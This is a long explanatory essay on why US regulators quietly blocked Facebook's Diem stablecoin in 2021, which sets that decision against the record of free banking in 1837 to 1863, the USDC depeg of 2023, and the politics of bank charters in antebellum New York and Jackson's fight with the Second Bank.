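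Private pressure from a regulator is hard to challenge because it gives a bank no formal order to appeal. An agency that issues an order has to give reasons, which the bank can contest. Axios' *House GOP hears crypto firms on Operation Choke Point 2.0* (2025) reports that witnesses at a House hearing made this point about cryptocurrency companies, saying a regulator can discourage something without ever telling banks not to do it.

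The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) collected examples, mostly from 2022 onwards. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sent banks letters asking them to "pause" cryptocurrency projects, and made long requests for documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, required a "non-objection" letter before a bank could start, so it could block a project without refusing it. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve said that issuing tokens on open networks was "highly likely" to conflict with safe banking. That same month, the three agencies said jointly that banks were neither prohibited nor discouraged from serving any type of customer.

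The staff report is partisan, and it cites a podcast interview with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sat on Facebook's board, for its count of at least 30 firms and people cut off from banking. But the letters and policy statements are public, and they show how supervisors can delay a project indefinitely. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, agreed in a statement from the OCC (2025) that earlier officials had discouraged banks from dealing in digital assets. His agreement adds little, because he was a Trump appointee endorsing a Republican report about a Democratic administration. The OCC has since stopped using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass a bank, as a supervisory tool, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025).

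Most of these letters came too late to explain what happened to Diem. The Federal Reserve did not publish its non-objection procedure for dollar tokens until August 2023, two years after Silvergate would have needed an answer. In 2021, therefore, it had no published procedure for giving or refusing the bank approval.

All stablecoin issuers need banks to some extent, but an issuer that loses its bank can usually look for another. Diem had made Silvergate the exclusive issuer of its stablecoin, so replacing the bank would have meant starting the plan again.

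### What Marcus, Yellen and Powell did

Marcus gave his account in a post on X in late 2024, which Ledger Insights' *David Marcus alleges Janet Yellen nixed Libra/Diem stablecoin* quotes at length. He wrote that by 2021 Powell was ready to let Diem go ahead in a limited way. Then Janet Yellen, who had become treasury secretary that January, told Powell that allowing the project would be "political suicide" and that she would not support him if he allowed it. Shortly afterwards, he said, the Federal Reserve arranged calls with the participating banks, and on each call its general counsel read out a prepared statement that it could not stop a launch but that "we are not comfortable with you doing so".

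Marcus called this "100% a political kill" and maintained that no legal or regulatory obstacle remained. He had already told a conference in 2022 that Diem "was killed for political reasons", according to Ledger Insights' *David Marcus slams regulators for politicizing Libra stablecoin*. He admitted that the details about Yellen and Powell are hearsay, since he had not been in the room, and advised readers to be sceptical of them.

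The Financial Times had published a milder version in 2022, based on unnamed sources, in which Yellen left the decision to Powell but made clear that she would not shield him from the political consequences. In both versions Yellen withheld her support and Powell made the decision, but they differ over whether she told him what to decide. The difference may have been small, since a Federal Reserve chair who expects to face an angry Congress alone already has a strong reason to refuse. Powell's term as chair was due to end in February 2022, and President Biden had not yet decided whether to reappoint him. It is unknown whether that influenced Powell.

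The two versions may not be independent, because the people who spoke to the newspaper could also have been the people who told Marcus. The Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), published when Diem sold its assets, is better evidence. Levey wrote that federal regulators had given positive feedback on the network's design, but that Diem's talks with them had made clear that the project "could not move ahead". He added that an unnamed senior regulator had called it the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen. The statement is one-sided, but it dates from the time of the events and Levey took part in the talks. It confirms that regulators discouraged the launch, but does not mention Yellen or politics.

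The account of the calls to the banks rests on Marcus's word. He did not name the banks, but others could check his account, since several people must have heard the statement and a written text presumably existed. The account is also legally puzzling, because the Federal Reserve does have powers over its member banks. It can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the Federal Reserve Act lets it limit what state-chartered members may do, a power it invoked in its January 2023 announcement. If the general counsel did tell the banks that the Federal Reserve could not stop them, the Federal Reserve may have doubted that a formal order would survive a challenge, or it may have preferred not to defend one in public.

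Marcus's word "political" is fair if it means that officials weighed the reaction in Washington and used their discretion where no rule decided the matter. They could still have had genuine worries about the coin.

### The gaps that officials described

On 1 November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main markets regulators, published a report on stablecoins with the FDIC and the OCC. Yellen called existing oversight "inconsistent and fragmented" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Report and Recommendations on Stablecoins* (2021).

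The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Interagency Report on Stablecoins* describes what officials thought they could not control. No common standard governed what issuers held in reserve or when they had to redeem coins. Some issuers claimed the right to postpone redemptions for seven days or suspend them altogether. Several companies might share the work of running one coin, so a regulator could supervise the issuer and still see little of the others.

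The last problem applied to Diem. Silvergate would have held the reserve, a Diem subsidiary would have run the network, and Facebook could have held most users' coins in its wallet. Under the Bank Service Company Act, regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for a bank, but the agencies warned that this power might depend on how a stablecoin's companies had arranged their contracts. If Facebook's wallet had no contract with Silvergate, examiners might have had no clear right to inspect the part of the system that worried Congress most.

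The agencies asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins, to limit issuers' ties to commercial companies, and to put wallet companies under federal oversight. They also suggested that Congress consider limiting wallet companies' commercial ties and their use of customers' payment data. Levey claimed the report had validated many of Diem's core features. He was right about the bank issuer, which Diem already had, but the proposed limits on wallet companies could have kept Facebook, and with it most of Diem's potential users, out of the project.

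The report appeared months after the crucial conversations would have taken place, since Marcus's August 2021 blog post had already convinced Ledger Insights that the project was over. Officials could have written it partly to justify a decision they had already made. But the House Republican staff found documents showing that bank regulators spent most of 2022 working out minimum standards for banks that took part in stablecoins. Because the staff were hostile to these regulators, their finding is good evidence that the Federal Reserve had no agreed standard against which to approve Silvergate's plan in the summer of 2021.

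The gap gave the Federal Reserve a reason for caution, but it did not make the plan illegal. The agencies wrote that, until Congress acted, they would use their existing powers to address the risks as far as they could. Privately discouraging a bank is one way to do that.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

One explanation is that governments stopped Libra to protect their currencies and banks. European governments objected to it as a threat to their control of money, and Pistor (2021), writing just after the project moved to the United States, compared its failure to the old struggles between church and state. This explanation fits 2019, when Libra had its own unit of account and ministers attacked it on those grounds. It does not fit the American decision of 2021, because by then the coin was no rival to the dollar.

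Officials had some interest in protecting banks. The working group warned that loans could become more expensive if households moved their deposits into stablecoins. Its proposal to let only insured banks issue stablecoins would also have kept out the banks' newest competitors. But Diem already planned to issue through a bank, and Marcus, who had good reason to blame the banks, said they had been intimidated.

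Opposition to the coin weakened somewhat as its design improved, as one would expect if officials were mainly worried about the design. In 2019 Facebook had few answers, and Marcus told Hackett that press leaks had forced it to announce the project early. By May 2021 the Swiss application was well advanced, and Ledger Insights noticed that Powell had begun to speak about stablecoins in a more balanced way. But officials then discouraged the safest version of the coin while riskier ones were growing quickly. The stablecoin market rose from 21.5 billion dollars in October 2020 to 127.9 billion a year later, according to the working group, and some issuers reportedly held company debt and other digital assets in their reserves.

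This is less inconsistent than it looks, because officials had much less power over those issuers than over Silvergate, and Facebook's coin could have grown far faster than any of theirs. Even the lower estimate given earlier, 24 billion dollars, was more than the whole stablecoin market of October 2020. Silvergate would also have been a fragile issuer. Its cryptocurrency customers withdrew most of their deposits in late 2022, and it announced in March 2023 that it would close. Officials could not have known this in 2021, but they could see that the bank depended on one volatile industry. The explanation therefore remains plausible as a worry about the scale of the coin and the strength of its issuer, but it is much weaker as a worry about the reserve.

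Distrust of Facebook best explains why many opponents did not change their minds when Libra's design changed. The senators' letter of October 2019 dwelt on Facebook's record on privacy, disinformation and election interference, which a better reserve could not fix. When Hackett asked what Libra's backers could do to satisfy him, the Democratic congressman Sherman laughed and compared them to Beelzebub trying to get into heaven in a new suit. Circle had issued a dollar stablecoin since 2018 without prompting calls for a moratorium. Its coin and Diem's final version were similar on paper, and the largest difference was the company behind the wallet.

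But Facebook's size is part of what people distrusted, so the timing cannot fully separate distrust of the company from worry about scale. Distrust also cannot explain what happened later. When Meta returned to stablecoins in 2026, the news attracted little attention (Roberts 2026), although Senator Elizabeth Warren still objected (Fortune 2026). Distrust of the company had not obviously faded, but by then Congress had passed the GENIUS Act and a new administration had withdrawn much of the earlier guidance to banks. Both changes made Meta's return easier, and they came so close together that it is hard to tell how much either one alone would have helped Diem.

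## Was private money stable in the free-banking era?

In May 2021, twelve days after Diem moved its plans to the United States, the Federal Reserve governor Lael Brainard told a cryptocurrency conference that competing private banknotes had brought fraud and instability in the nineteenth century. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at a hearing in June, saying banks had issued "wildcat notes" with no assets behind them. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *What Does U.S. Free Banking Tell Us About Stablecoins?* (2025) cites and disputes both remarks.

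Brainard and Warren were referring to the free-banking era of 1837 to 1863, when anyone who met published conditions could open a bank and issue notes without a special act of the state legislature. The era's record is better than either of them suggested. Most banks that closed paid their noteholders in full, and fraud was uncommon outside Michigan. But banks tended to fail in clusters when the bonds behind their notes lost value, and even notes from sound banks often traded below par far from the bank that issued them. Critics often treat fraud, bad reserve assets and the cost of using notes that were not at par as one problem, though the evidence on each is quite different.

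### How a free bank issued notes

A free bank bought bonds, usually those of American states, and deposited them with a state official. It could then issue notes up to the value of the bonds and lend or spend them. It collected the interest on the bonds as long as it exchanged its notes for gold or silver coin on demand. Rolnick and Weber (1983) explain in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* that if a bank refused even one noteholder, the state closed it, sold the bonds and used the money to pay all the noteholders.

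Suppose a bank deposits bonds with a face value of 100,000 dollars, trading at par, and issues 100,000 dollars of notes. It also keeps 10,000 dollars in coin. If the bonds pay 6 per cent, the bank receives 6,000 dollars a year and pays its noteholders nothing. A stablecoin issuer earns seigniorage in the same way.

If bond prices then fall by a fifth, the bonds are worth 80,000 dollars, and the bank has to deposit another 20,000 dollars of assets or take 20,000 dollars of notes out of circulation. *A brief history of bank notes in the United States* (Carlson 2026) describes this rule. If the bank's owners can provide the money, noteholders lose nothing.

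If they cannot, the bank fails. Noteholders who can claim only the bonds recover 80 cents on the dollar. Most free-banking laws also gave them first claim on the bank's other assets, so the coin would raise this to 90 cents. Noteholders who reached the bank early would do better because they could redeem at par. If they took all 10,000 dollars of coin, holders of the remaining 90,000 dollars of notes would share 80,000 dollars, or about 89 cents on the dollar.

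These noteholders had less reason to run than the stablecoin holders in the earlier example. The state held the bonds, so a free bank could not sell them to pay the first people to redeem, and latecomers still had a claim on them. But noteholders could still lose money if the price of the bonds fell.

### How much noteholders lost

Banking histories long treated the era as a disaster. John Knox, writing in 1903, described Indiana notes that were worth 80 cents one afternoon and 65 the next morning. The economists Rolnick and Weber checked such accounts against state auditors' original reports. They chose New York, which had the best reputation, Minnesota, which had one of the worst, and Wisconsin and Indiana, which had gone through good and bad periods. They counted a bank as a failure only if it had closed and paid its noteholders less than par.

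| State | Free banks | Closed | Paid noteholders less than par | Estimated loss to noteholders | Loss per dollar of failed banks' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 | 34 | $597,000 | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 | 37 | $503,000 | 24 cents |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 | 24 | $374,000 | 11 to 15 cents |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 | 9 | $165,000 | 71 cents |
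| All four | 709 | 339 | 104 | $1.64 million | |

Almost half the banks closed, but of the 678 banks whose redemption records Rolnick and Weber could find, only 15 per cent paid noteholders less than par. They estimated the loss at 1.64 million dollars, within a range of 1.4 to 2.1 million. That was small compared with the amount of money in use, since New York's free banks alone had 24.5 million dollars of notes outstanding at the end of 1859.

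They also calculated how much a dollar note picked at random would eventually have paid. In New York the figure never fell below 99 cents. It fell to 88 cents in Wisconsin in January 1861 and to 92 cents in Indiana in 1853, and in Minnesota it was 50 cents or less until July 1859.

These figures probably make free banking look safer than it was, because they ignore the time people spent waiting for their money and leave out Michigan and Illinois. Rolnick and Weber suspected that historians had exaggerated Michigan's losses too. They relied on a forecast from January 1839, when commissioners winding up more than 20 banks there expected all but two to cover their notes. George Selgin, an economist who favours free banking, estimates in an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute that the public lost a million dollars or more in Michigan.

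Noteholder losses were also only part of the damage. In Wisconsin, the notes in circulation fell from $4.3 million in January 1861 to $1.4 million a year later. Even people who got full value for their notes then had to find something else to pay with.

### Wildcat banks

A wildcat bank supposedly had its office where only wildcats roamed, so that few people could redeem its notes. Rockoff (1974) defined wildcat banking more usefully as issuing far more notes than a bank could hope to keep redeeming. Dwyer (1996) explains in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* that a remote office helped because a bank that redeemed few of its notes needed less coin and could hold more interest-paying assets.

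Some laws made fraud profitable. If bonds with a face value of $100,000 were trading at $80,000 and the state valued them at par, a banker could buy them for $80,000, receive $100,000 of notes and spend them all. If he then abandoned the bank, he would be $20,000 richer, and his noteholders would be left with bonds worth 80 cents for each dollar of notes. Rockoff blamed much of the trouble in free banking on states that valued bonds this way. The noteholders recover the same amount as in the earlier example, but here the bonds were worth less than the notes from the first day, and the banker knew it.

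Michigan's free-banking law failed for a different reason. It took effect in March 1837, and in May a financial panic led banks across the country to stop redeeming their notes in coin. In June the state let its banks, including free banks that had not yet opened, suspend redemption until May 1838. About 40 new banks opened within a year, and none of them had to redeem notes for months.

The best-known stories of the era come from Michigan's bank commissioners. Bankers moved the same box of coin from bank to bank ahead of the inspectors, or covered a keg of nails with a layer of silver. By December 1839 only four of the state's free banks were left. The collateral included farm mortgages that appraisers had overvalued, so seizing it did not fully repay noteholders.

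Michigan was unusual. Selgin reports that careful estimates of the number of wildcat banks run from several dozen to 173, with no more than about 90 open in any one year. About 2,450 state banks opened between 1790 and 1863, of which 872 were free banks, so even by the highest estimate wildcats were only a fifth of free banks and 7 per cent of all state banks. The estimates vary because scholars use different tests, such as how long a bank lasted, how much coin it held and how few people lived near it. In all of the estimates, the wildcats were in five states: Michigan, Minnesota, Indiana, Wisconsin and Illinois.

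Selgin's choice of cases suits his argument, but less committed writers support his low estimate of fraud. Dwyer, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, looked at the notorious cases and found little evidence that free banks were even imprudent. Zhang and Gorton, the strongest critics of private money, also reject wildcat banking as the cause of the failures, in a passage that the Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes. Warren's claim that the notes had nothing behind them is therefore wrong for nearly all free banks.

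### Failure through falling bonds

Illinois banks had a good record before 1861. Of the 14 that had gone out of business by then, only one had caused its noteholders a loss. In October 1860 the state's free banks had issued more than $11 million of notes. They held less than $303,000 in coin, under 3 cents per dollar of notes, but the state held more than $12 million of bonds as security for the notes.

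More than 9.5 million dollars of those bonds came from states that were about to join the Confederacy. By the eve of the Civil War, most Southern bonds were worth about half their face value. If all the Southern bonds had fallen by half and the others had kept their value, the collateral would have been worth about 7.25 million dollars, or 66 cents for each dollar of notes. Ninety Illinois banks closed within a year, and Selgin writes that noteholders lost millions. All of Wisconsin's failures in Rolnick and Weber's data also occurred in 1860 and 1861.

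The rules help explain why so many banks held the same bonds. Many states let a bank issue notes up to the face value of its bonds or their market price, whichever was lower. Most state bonds traded above par, and Southern bonds were cheaper, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute points out. A bank that spent $100,000 on bonds at 110 got a face value of about $91,000 and could issue that much in notes. If it bought Southern bonds at 101, it could issue about $99,000. Banks therefore earned more by buying bonds that investors already thought were riskier.

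Rolnick and Weber concluded that the Illinois banks were victims of the war. The historian Dan Du calls many of them wildcats because they had never been ready to pay coin, made no loans and sometimes had no office that anyone could find. Both descriptions can be true, because a bank that earns its income from bond interest and keeps almost no coin can serve the public well for years if the bonds hold their value. People in Illinois accepted these banks' notes because they had little other money.

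Ownership also mattered. In a study of Illinois banks, Economopoulos found that those owned by Chicago's private bankers generally closed without loss to noteholders, while losses at other banks depended on the bonds they held. The private bankers may have taken more care because they had other businesses and reputations to protect, but the ownership pattern alone cannot prove this.

Falling bond prices were therefore the main cause of the worst losses, and the laws meant to make notes safe had pushed banks towards the same long-term bonds. Louisiana took a more sensible approach in 1842, requiring banks to back their notes with precious metals or very short-term debt (Advisor Perspectives (2025)). Today's 93-day limit on treasury securities in American stablecoin reserves similarly protects against falling prices.

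### The cost of notes away from home

A note from a sound bank could still be worth less than its face value. The bank had to pay full value in coin at its own office or its agent's, but a bank elsewhere could refuse the note or buy it at a discount. The discount depended on how well the buyer knew the issuer and how much it cost to send the note back and bring the coin home. Carlson writes that merchants had to keep track of which notes their local banks would take, and at what price. Publishers sold magazines that listed the discounts, forged notes, and notes of failed banks.

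Suppose a merchant in Philadelphia earns 5 dollars of profit on a 100-dollar sale. If the customer pays with notes that the merchant's bank takes at a 2 per cent discount, the profit falls to 3 dollars. The merchant can raise the price for that customer or refuse the notes, but has to look up their value first. This takes time even when the notes turn out to be good.

Gary Gorton and Warren Weber collected the discounts on banknotes quoted in Philadelphia from 1832 to 1858. Carlson uses their data to show that the gaps between banks' discounts widened sharply in periods of financial stress. Notes from states with good collateral and supervision, such as New York, lost less value than those from states such as Michigan. Distance explained much of the discount in quiet times, but trust became more important when people were frightened.

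Selgin thinks critics exaggerate the cost. Most notes traded at par in their home markets, and he argues that discounts elsewhere mainly reflected the expense of returning notes to the issuing bank. He calculated what someone would have lost in October 1863 by buying every non-Confederate banknote in circulation at face value and selling them all to a note broker in New York or Chicago. The loss came to less than 1 per cent, even if every note the brokers called doubtful was worthless.

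That figure comes from the end of the era, after the failures of 1861 had removed many of the weakest banks. It also averages over all notes, whereas a shopkeeper needs to know whether each note is bad.

### Zhang and Gorton's argument

Zhang and Gorton base their argument on this last problem. A banknote is a private company's debt, so its value depends on assets that most people cannot inspect. Someone far from the bank must either investigate it or ask for a discount in case something is wrong. They concede that market prices may have reflected the risks quite accurately, but argue that haggling over each note made banknotes a poor way to pay. By their standard, free-bank notes fell short as money because people did not accept them with no questions asked.

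Zhang and Gorton worry about runs because people who accept a claim without knowing much about it will all start asking questions when bad news arrives. Bordo (2025) notes in *Stablecoins, the Genius Act* that the free-banking era had two severe panics in which people rushed to turn banknotes into coin. Zhang and Gorton expect runs on stablecoins too, because stablecoin holders also rely on assets they cannot inspect.

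In a later paper, *Making Money*, Gorton and two co-authors used the historical discounts on notes to measure how far they fell short of the no-questions-asked ideal. They found that notes got closer to it as railroads and the telegraph spread, but did not expect them ever to reach it. They concluded that only a government could supply money of that quality, and knew of no widely circulating private money that had achieved it without government backing.

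This is a much stronger claim than that American notes were inconvenient. It is also easier to refute, because one counterexample would be enough.

### Scotland, Sweden and New England

Selgin gives several examples of stable private money in a reply for the Cato Institute. Scottish banks had branches across the country, and their notes circulated at par throughout Scotland. Adam Smith, writing in 1776 with Scotland in mind, thought that notes a trusted bank always paid on demand were worth as much as gold. Many Scots preferred their banks' notes to gold coins.

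In Sweden, private banks issued notes alongside the state-founded Riksbank for most of the second half of the nineteenth century. In 1846 they began to accept one another's notes at par, and about ten years later one of them set up a central system for exchanging the notes. The Riksbank did not accept private notes at par until 1869. No private bank ever failed to redeem its notes in full, and the system ended in 1904 only because the government gave the Riksbank a monopoly.

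New England had more than a hundred banks, hardly any of them with branches, yet their notes traded at par throughout the region from about 1825 to 1858. The Suffolk Bank in Boston collected the notes and settled what the banks owed one another. If one bank held 500 dollars of another's notes, and the second held 450 dollars of the first's, only 50 dollars of coin had to move. This netting removed most of the expense that kept notes below par elsewhere.

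Such exchanges also limited how many notes a bank could issue. If a bank issued too many, the extra notes soon reached its competitors, who sent them back and drained its coin. Selgin regards this clearing process as the main discipline in free banking. Tyler Watts, in Econlib's *Stable/Genius* (2025), hopes that redemption will discipline stablecoin issuers in the same way. But an issuer that must hold a dollar of assets for every token cannot issue too many, though it can still choose bad assets.

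Besides exchanging notes, the Suffolk Bank lent reserves to other banks during the Panic of 1837 and afterwards, as Rolnick, Weber and Smith found in *The Suffolk Bank and the Panic of 1837*. It was a private commercial bank doing part of a central bank's job. Its example supports Selgin's case against the claim that only governments can bring notes to par. But New England had uniform money because its other banks depended on a single bank at the centre.

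### Canada

Canada is the closest comparison with the United States, since it was about as large and had a much smaller railroad network. Its banks could open branches and did not have to back their notes with bonds. They could issue notes up to roughly the amount of their capital, and shareholders of a failed bank could lose their investment and owe as much again. From 1880 noteholders had first claim on the bank's assets. Of the 55 banks that existed between 1866 and 1890, only three failed with losses to noteholders, according to *Canadian Bank Notes and Dominion Notes* (Fung, Hendry and Weber, 2017).

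Canadian notes still often traded at a discount far from where they were issued, as did the notes of banks that had suspended payment. The Bank Act of 1890 dealt with both problems by requiring every bank to arrange to redeem its notes in seven cities, from Halifax to Victoria, and to pay into a fund that would redeem the notes of suspended banks. Those notes would also earn 6 per cent interest until holders could redeem them. Canadian notes then traded at par everywhere. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the Act, and conclude that private digital currencies will also need government intervention to be perfectly safe and uniform.

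Selgin replies that the discounts were already small and disappearing. In December 1888 a banker sent the other banks a plan for keeping notes at par and for a shared safety fund. Most of them had agreed to redeem one another's notes before Parliament acted, so on his account the Act approved what the banks had already done.

He has the stronger argument on geographical discounts, because the agreements came before the law, but not on the safety fund. Without a law, a bank could stay out of the fund while its notes benefited from public confidence in the other banks' notes, and a weak bank could leave when the others demanded more money. Bordo credits both the government and the banks, which worked together as a cartel.

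The four systems did better than most of the United States because noteholders could redeem their notes easily and close to home, through branches or other banks. American law generally confined free banks to a single office. Canadian banks also spread their risks across many kinds of loan instead of concentrating on state bonds, and their shareholders stood to lose more. Selgin's examples therefore show that private money can reach par, but not that it will do so under all rules. Bordo thinks that nearly every private system eventually broke down in a large shock, and Sweden is at best a partial exception because its notes depended on the Riksbank's money.

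Ager and Spargoli (2013), in *Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth*, found that American free-banking laws led to more new banks and more failures, but also to higher output per person. A state might reasonably accept some failures in return for easier credit. Today's stablecoin issuers mostly buy government debt and do not lend to farmers or shopkeepers, so they cannot claim the same benefit.

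### USDC in March 2023

The Bitcoin Policy Institute argues that the old reasons for discounts no longer apply, because holders can return a token to its issuer at once and easily look up the market value of a reserve. When it published its essay in September 2025, the two largest stablecoins were trading within a few hundredths of a cent of a dollar. The argument answers the problem of distance well, but prices in quiet periods are weak evidence of how a coin behaves when people doubt its reserve, and Circle's USDC had already faced such doubts.

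Silicon Valley Bank failed early on Friday 10 March 2023, after customers had withdrawn more than 40 billion dollars in a day. Schwartz (2023) reported that evening that Circle had disclosed holding part of its 9.88 billion dollars of cash reserves at the bank, but not how much. Holders began to redeem USDC without knowing the amount. At about 10 p.m. Circle announced that it had been unable to withdraw 3.3 billion dollars, around 8 per cent of USDC's total reserve.

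Even if the whole deposit had been lost, the remaining assets would have covered about 92 cents of each dollar of USDC, but the price fell to 86 cents. Circle had little capital to cover the loss of that deposit. Its shareholders' equity was only $0.34 billion at the end of 2023, according to *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025).

The missing deposit alone cannot account for the extra 6 cents. Circle had almost stopped redeeming USDC for the weekend because banks were closed, so holders who wanted dollars immediately had to sell to someone willing to wait. Buyers may also have worried that Circle would lose other bank deposits. Someone who bought at 86 cents and redeemed at par on Monday made about 16 per cent. The price of a doubtful banknote in the nineteenth century likewise reflected both the risk of loss and the difficulty of redeeming it.

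The run continued after redemptions stopped because holders of a stablecoin can keep selling it to each other, while depositors at a closed bank have to wait. On 11 March, trading in USDC reached nearly 2 billion dollars an hour. Circle promised to cover any shortfall, with outside capital if necessary, which helped the price but did not bring it back to a dollar.

On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that they would protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. The price of USDC rose sharply and returned to a dollar after Circle resumed redemptions on Monday. By Wednesday, Circle had redeemed 3.8 billion dollars of USDC.

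The price fell because Circle had put some of its reserve in an asset that turned out to be risky, not because of fraud. The Illinois banks had done much the same with Southern bonds, on a larger scale. Difficulty redeeming the coins then made the fall worse. Even in normal times, most holders cannot redeem a stablecoin directly and must sell it to someone else. Carlson cites research showing that USDC, which many firms can redeem with its issuer, strays from par less than Tether's USDT, which few can. Access to the issuer now matters much as distance from the issuing bank once did.

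The run also spread to other coins. An automated exchange for Dai, a stablecoin that users create by depositing other cryptocurrencies, swapped one Dai for one USDC whatever the market price. Scottish and Swedish banks had also accepted one another's notes at par, but they could present those notes for payment, whereas Dai's system was accepting USDC while USDC's issuer was not redeeming it. Holders deposited about a billion USDC on each of the two worst days, and the price of Dai fell along with USDC. The organisation behind Dai voted within hours to tighten the limits, but its rules delayed the change by 48 hours, by which time the crisis had mostly passed.

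Du and colleagues think that without the government's announcement, the pressure might have lasted and forced Circle to sell treasury securities during a banking crisis. Circle could probably still have paid most of what it owed, since more than nine-tenths of its reserve was held outside the failed bank. But holders got back the full dollar because officials chose to protect the bank's customers, and Circle happened to be one of them.

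## Who gained power from private banknotes, and why did the state replace them?

Before free banking, opening a bank in New York or most other states required a charter, which was a special act of the legislature. Legislatures granted few charters, so each was worth a lot of money, and the politicians in charge could choose who got one. Free banking took away most of that choice. It also benefited state governments, because banks had to buy bonds before they could issue notes. During the Civil War, the federal government copied the arrangement for its own bonds and then taxed state banknotes out of use.

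### Charters as political favours

New York's bank charters attracted bribery from the start. Bodenhorn (2006), in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*, describes the worst early scandal. In 1812 the promoters of the Bank of America asked for a charter with $6 million in capital, six times that of the city's largest bank. They were Federalists, so they hired two prominent Republicans to lobby the Republican-controlled legislature. The governor accused five legislators of taking bribes and suspended the legislature for sixty days. One of the bank's agents, a former clergyman, went to prison, but the case against the two chief lobbyists collapsed when a state senator and the speaker of the Assembly refused to testify. The legislature approved the charter soon after it reconvened.

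In the 1820s Martin Van Buren, the future president, built a political machine that rewarded loyal supporters with bank charters. His opponents called it the Albany Regency. Between 1830 and 1837 the Assembly received 535 petitions for charters, and only 53 became law. Promoters usually offered legislators free shares in the proposed bank instead of cash. The shares were worthless unless the charter passed, so legislators who accepted them had a financial reason to support it.

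Ordinary investors wanted bank shares too, since those of New York City banks regularly traded at 25 to 30 per cent above face value. In 1836 about 500 people applied for shares in the Jefferson County Bank. The nine men appointed to distribute them, five of whom belonged to Van Buren's party, took 250 each, the legal limit. Seven other men took 7,695 between them. When state commissioners investigated, 36 men held all 12,000 shares.

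A party that chose a bank's shareholders could also influence who got its loans, because banks often lent to their own shareholders. Bodenhorn's evidence of this in New York is mostly anecdotal, and many of the bribery stories come from an opposition newspaper. The Jefferson County figures are more reliable because the commissioners who published them owed their jobs to Van Buren's party. The commissioners also suggested in their report that the case was typical.

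### Jackson and the Second Bank

Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter in 1816 and promised not to create a rival national bank in that time. The bank's supporters hoped it would restore a stable currency after the War of 1812, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Second Bank of the United States*. It had $35 million of capital, branches in many states, and the federal government's deposits. Its notes circulated far from where it issued them.

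In 1832, Congress voted to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States four years early, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. In his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, Jackson accepted that a national bank was useful to the government and the public, but objected that this one gave its shareholders a monopoly on the government's business and freed them from taxes that state banks had to pay. He wrote that laws granting such advantages "make the rich richer and the potent more powerful".

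Jackson also suspected the bank of meddling in politics. The government owned shares in the bank, and the administration asked it to investigate its officers' political conduct. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, replied that he and his directors had "not the slightest responsibility" to the Treasury on this subject, as quoted in American Heritage's *Old Hickory vs Nicholas Biddle and Second Bank*.

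Biddle then spent the bank's money defending it. In *Bankrolling the Republic*, the historian Stephen Campbell estimates that between the start of Jackson's presidency and the veto the bank spent 50,000 to 100,000 dollars on agents and on printing favourable reports and articles. One agent entertained Pennsylvania legislators and lent them up to 20 dollars at a time, which he never expected to get back. The bank also lent about 100,000 dollars to newspaper editors. Biddle kept a 15,000-dollar loan to the New York editor James Watson Webb off the bank's books and did not show the board Webb's application.

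Campbell regards the bank's secret loans to editors as bribery but most of its lending to politicians as ordinary business. The bank lent members of Congress about $237,000 in 1826, before Jackson took office, and almost the same amount in 1834. It lent them twice as much in 1832, when Congress was considering its charter, though the Senate report that listed these sums described the increase as temporary. Jackson's party had its own network of loyal supporters in publicly funded Post Office jobs.

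The bank's power over credit was harder to dismiss. In the autumn of 1833 Jackson ordered the Treasury to remove its deposits of 10 million dollars, equal to more than a quarter of the bank's capital. Biddle raised interest rates and insisted on prompt repayment. State banks and merchants who relied on the bank then had to cut their own lending, and the resulting slump lasted until the summer of 1834. Any bank that lost so many deposits would have had to lend less, but Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* cites some evidence that Biddle meant to cause enough hardship to convince Americans that they needed a national bank.

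If that was his plan, it failed. The slump turned merchants, farmers and friendly state governors against him, and the charter expired in March 1836. Jackson could beat the country's largest issuer because it depended on the government for both its charter and much of its money.

### Open entry

New York had tried to curb the corruption in 1821, when its new constitution required a two-thirds majority of both houses for every bank charter. Critics replied that promoters would just have to persuade more legislators. The rule made charters scarcer, and the state granted only twelve between 1821 and 1828. The Safety Fund Act of 1829 left the legislature in charge of granting charters, but it made newly chartered banks pay into a fund that would compensate the creditors of any that failed. An early draft of the act would have let anyone open a bank and issue notes backed by bonds, but Van Buren,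 then governor, rejected those provisions because his party would have lost a valuable source of rewards.

Opposition to bank charters grew out of a scandal over the Freemasons. In 1826 a man who had threatened to publish the Masons' secrets disappeared, and officials who were Masons obstructed the investigation. Protesters formed a political party, the Anti-Masons, which went on to attack all kinds of political privilege, including bank charters. After the financial panic of 1837, voters gave the Whigs control of the legislature, and a Senate committee declared the charter system "utterly at war with equal rights and free government". The legislature passed the free-banking law in April 1838.

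From 1838, a New York official checked whether an applicant had met the published conditions. Officials had much less discretion than legislators, so there was less reason to bribe them. Diem in 2021 was closer to a New York bank promoter before 1838, because it needed approval from officials who had published no conditions for granting it.

Banking spread across New York, but free banking was only part of the reason. The share of counties without a bank fell from 66 per cent in 1830 to 5 per cent in 1857, but it had already reached 27 per cent by 1837 because the Safety Fund had made legislators more willing to grant charters. Free banking had a clearer effect on the size of banks. Bodenhorn found that the average free bank's capital fell from 263,000 dollars in 1840 to 176,000 in 1850, while the average chartered bank's stayed at about 375,000. Supporters hoped that small banks would never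 gain the kind of influence Biddle's bank had.

### What state governments gained

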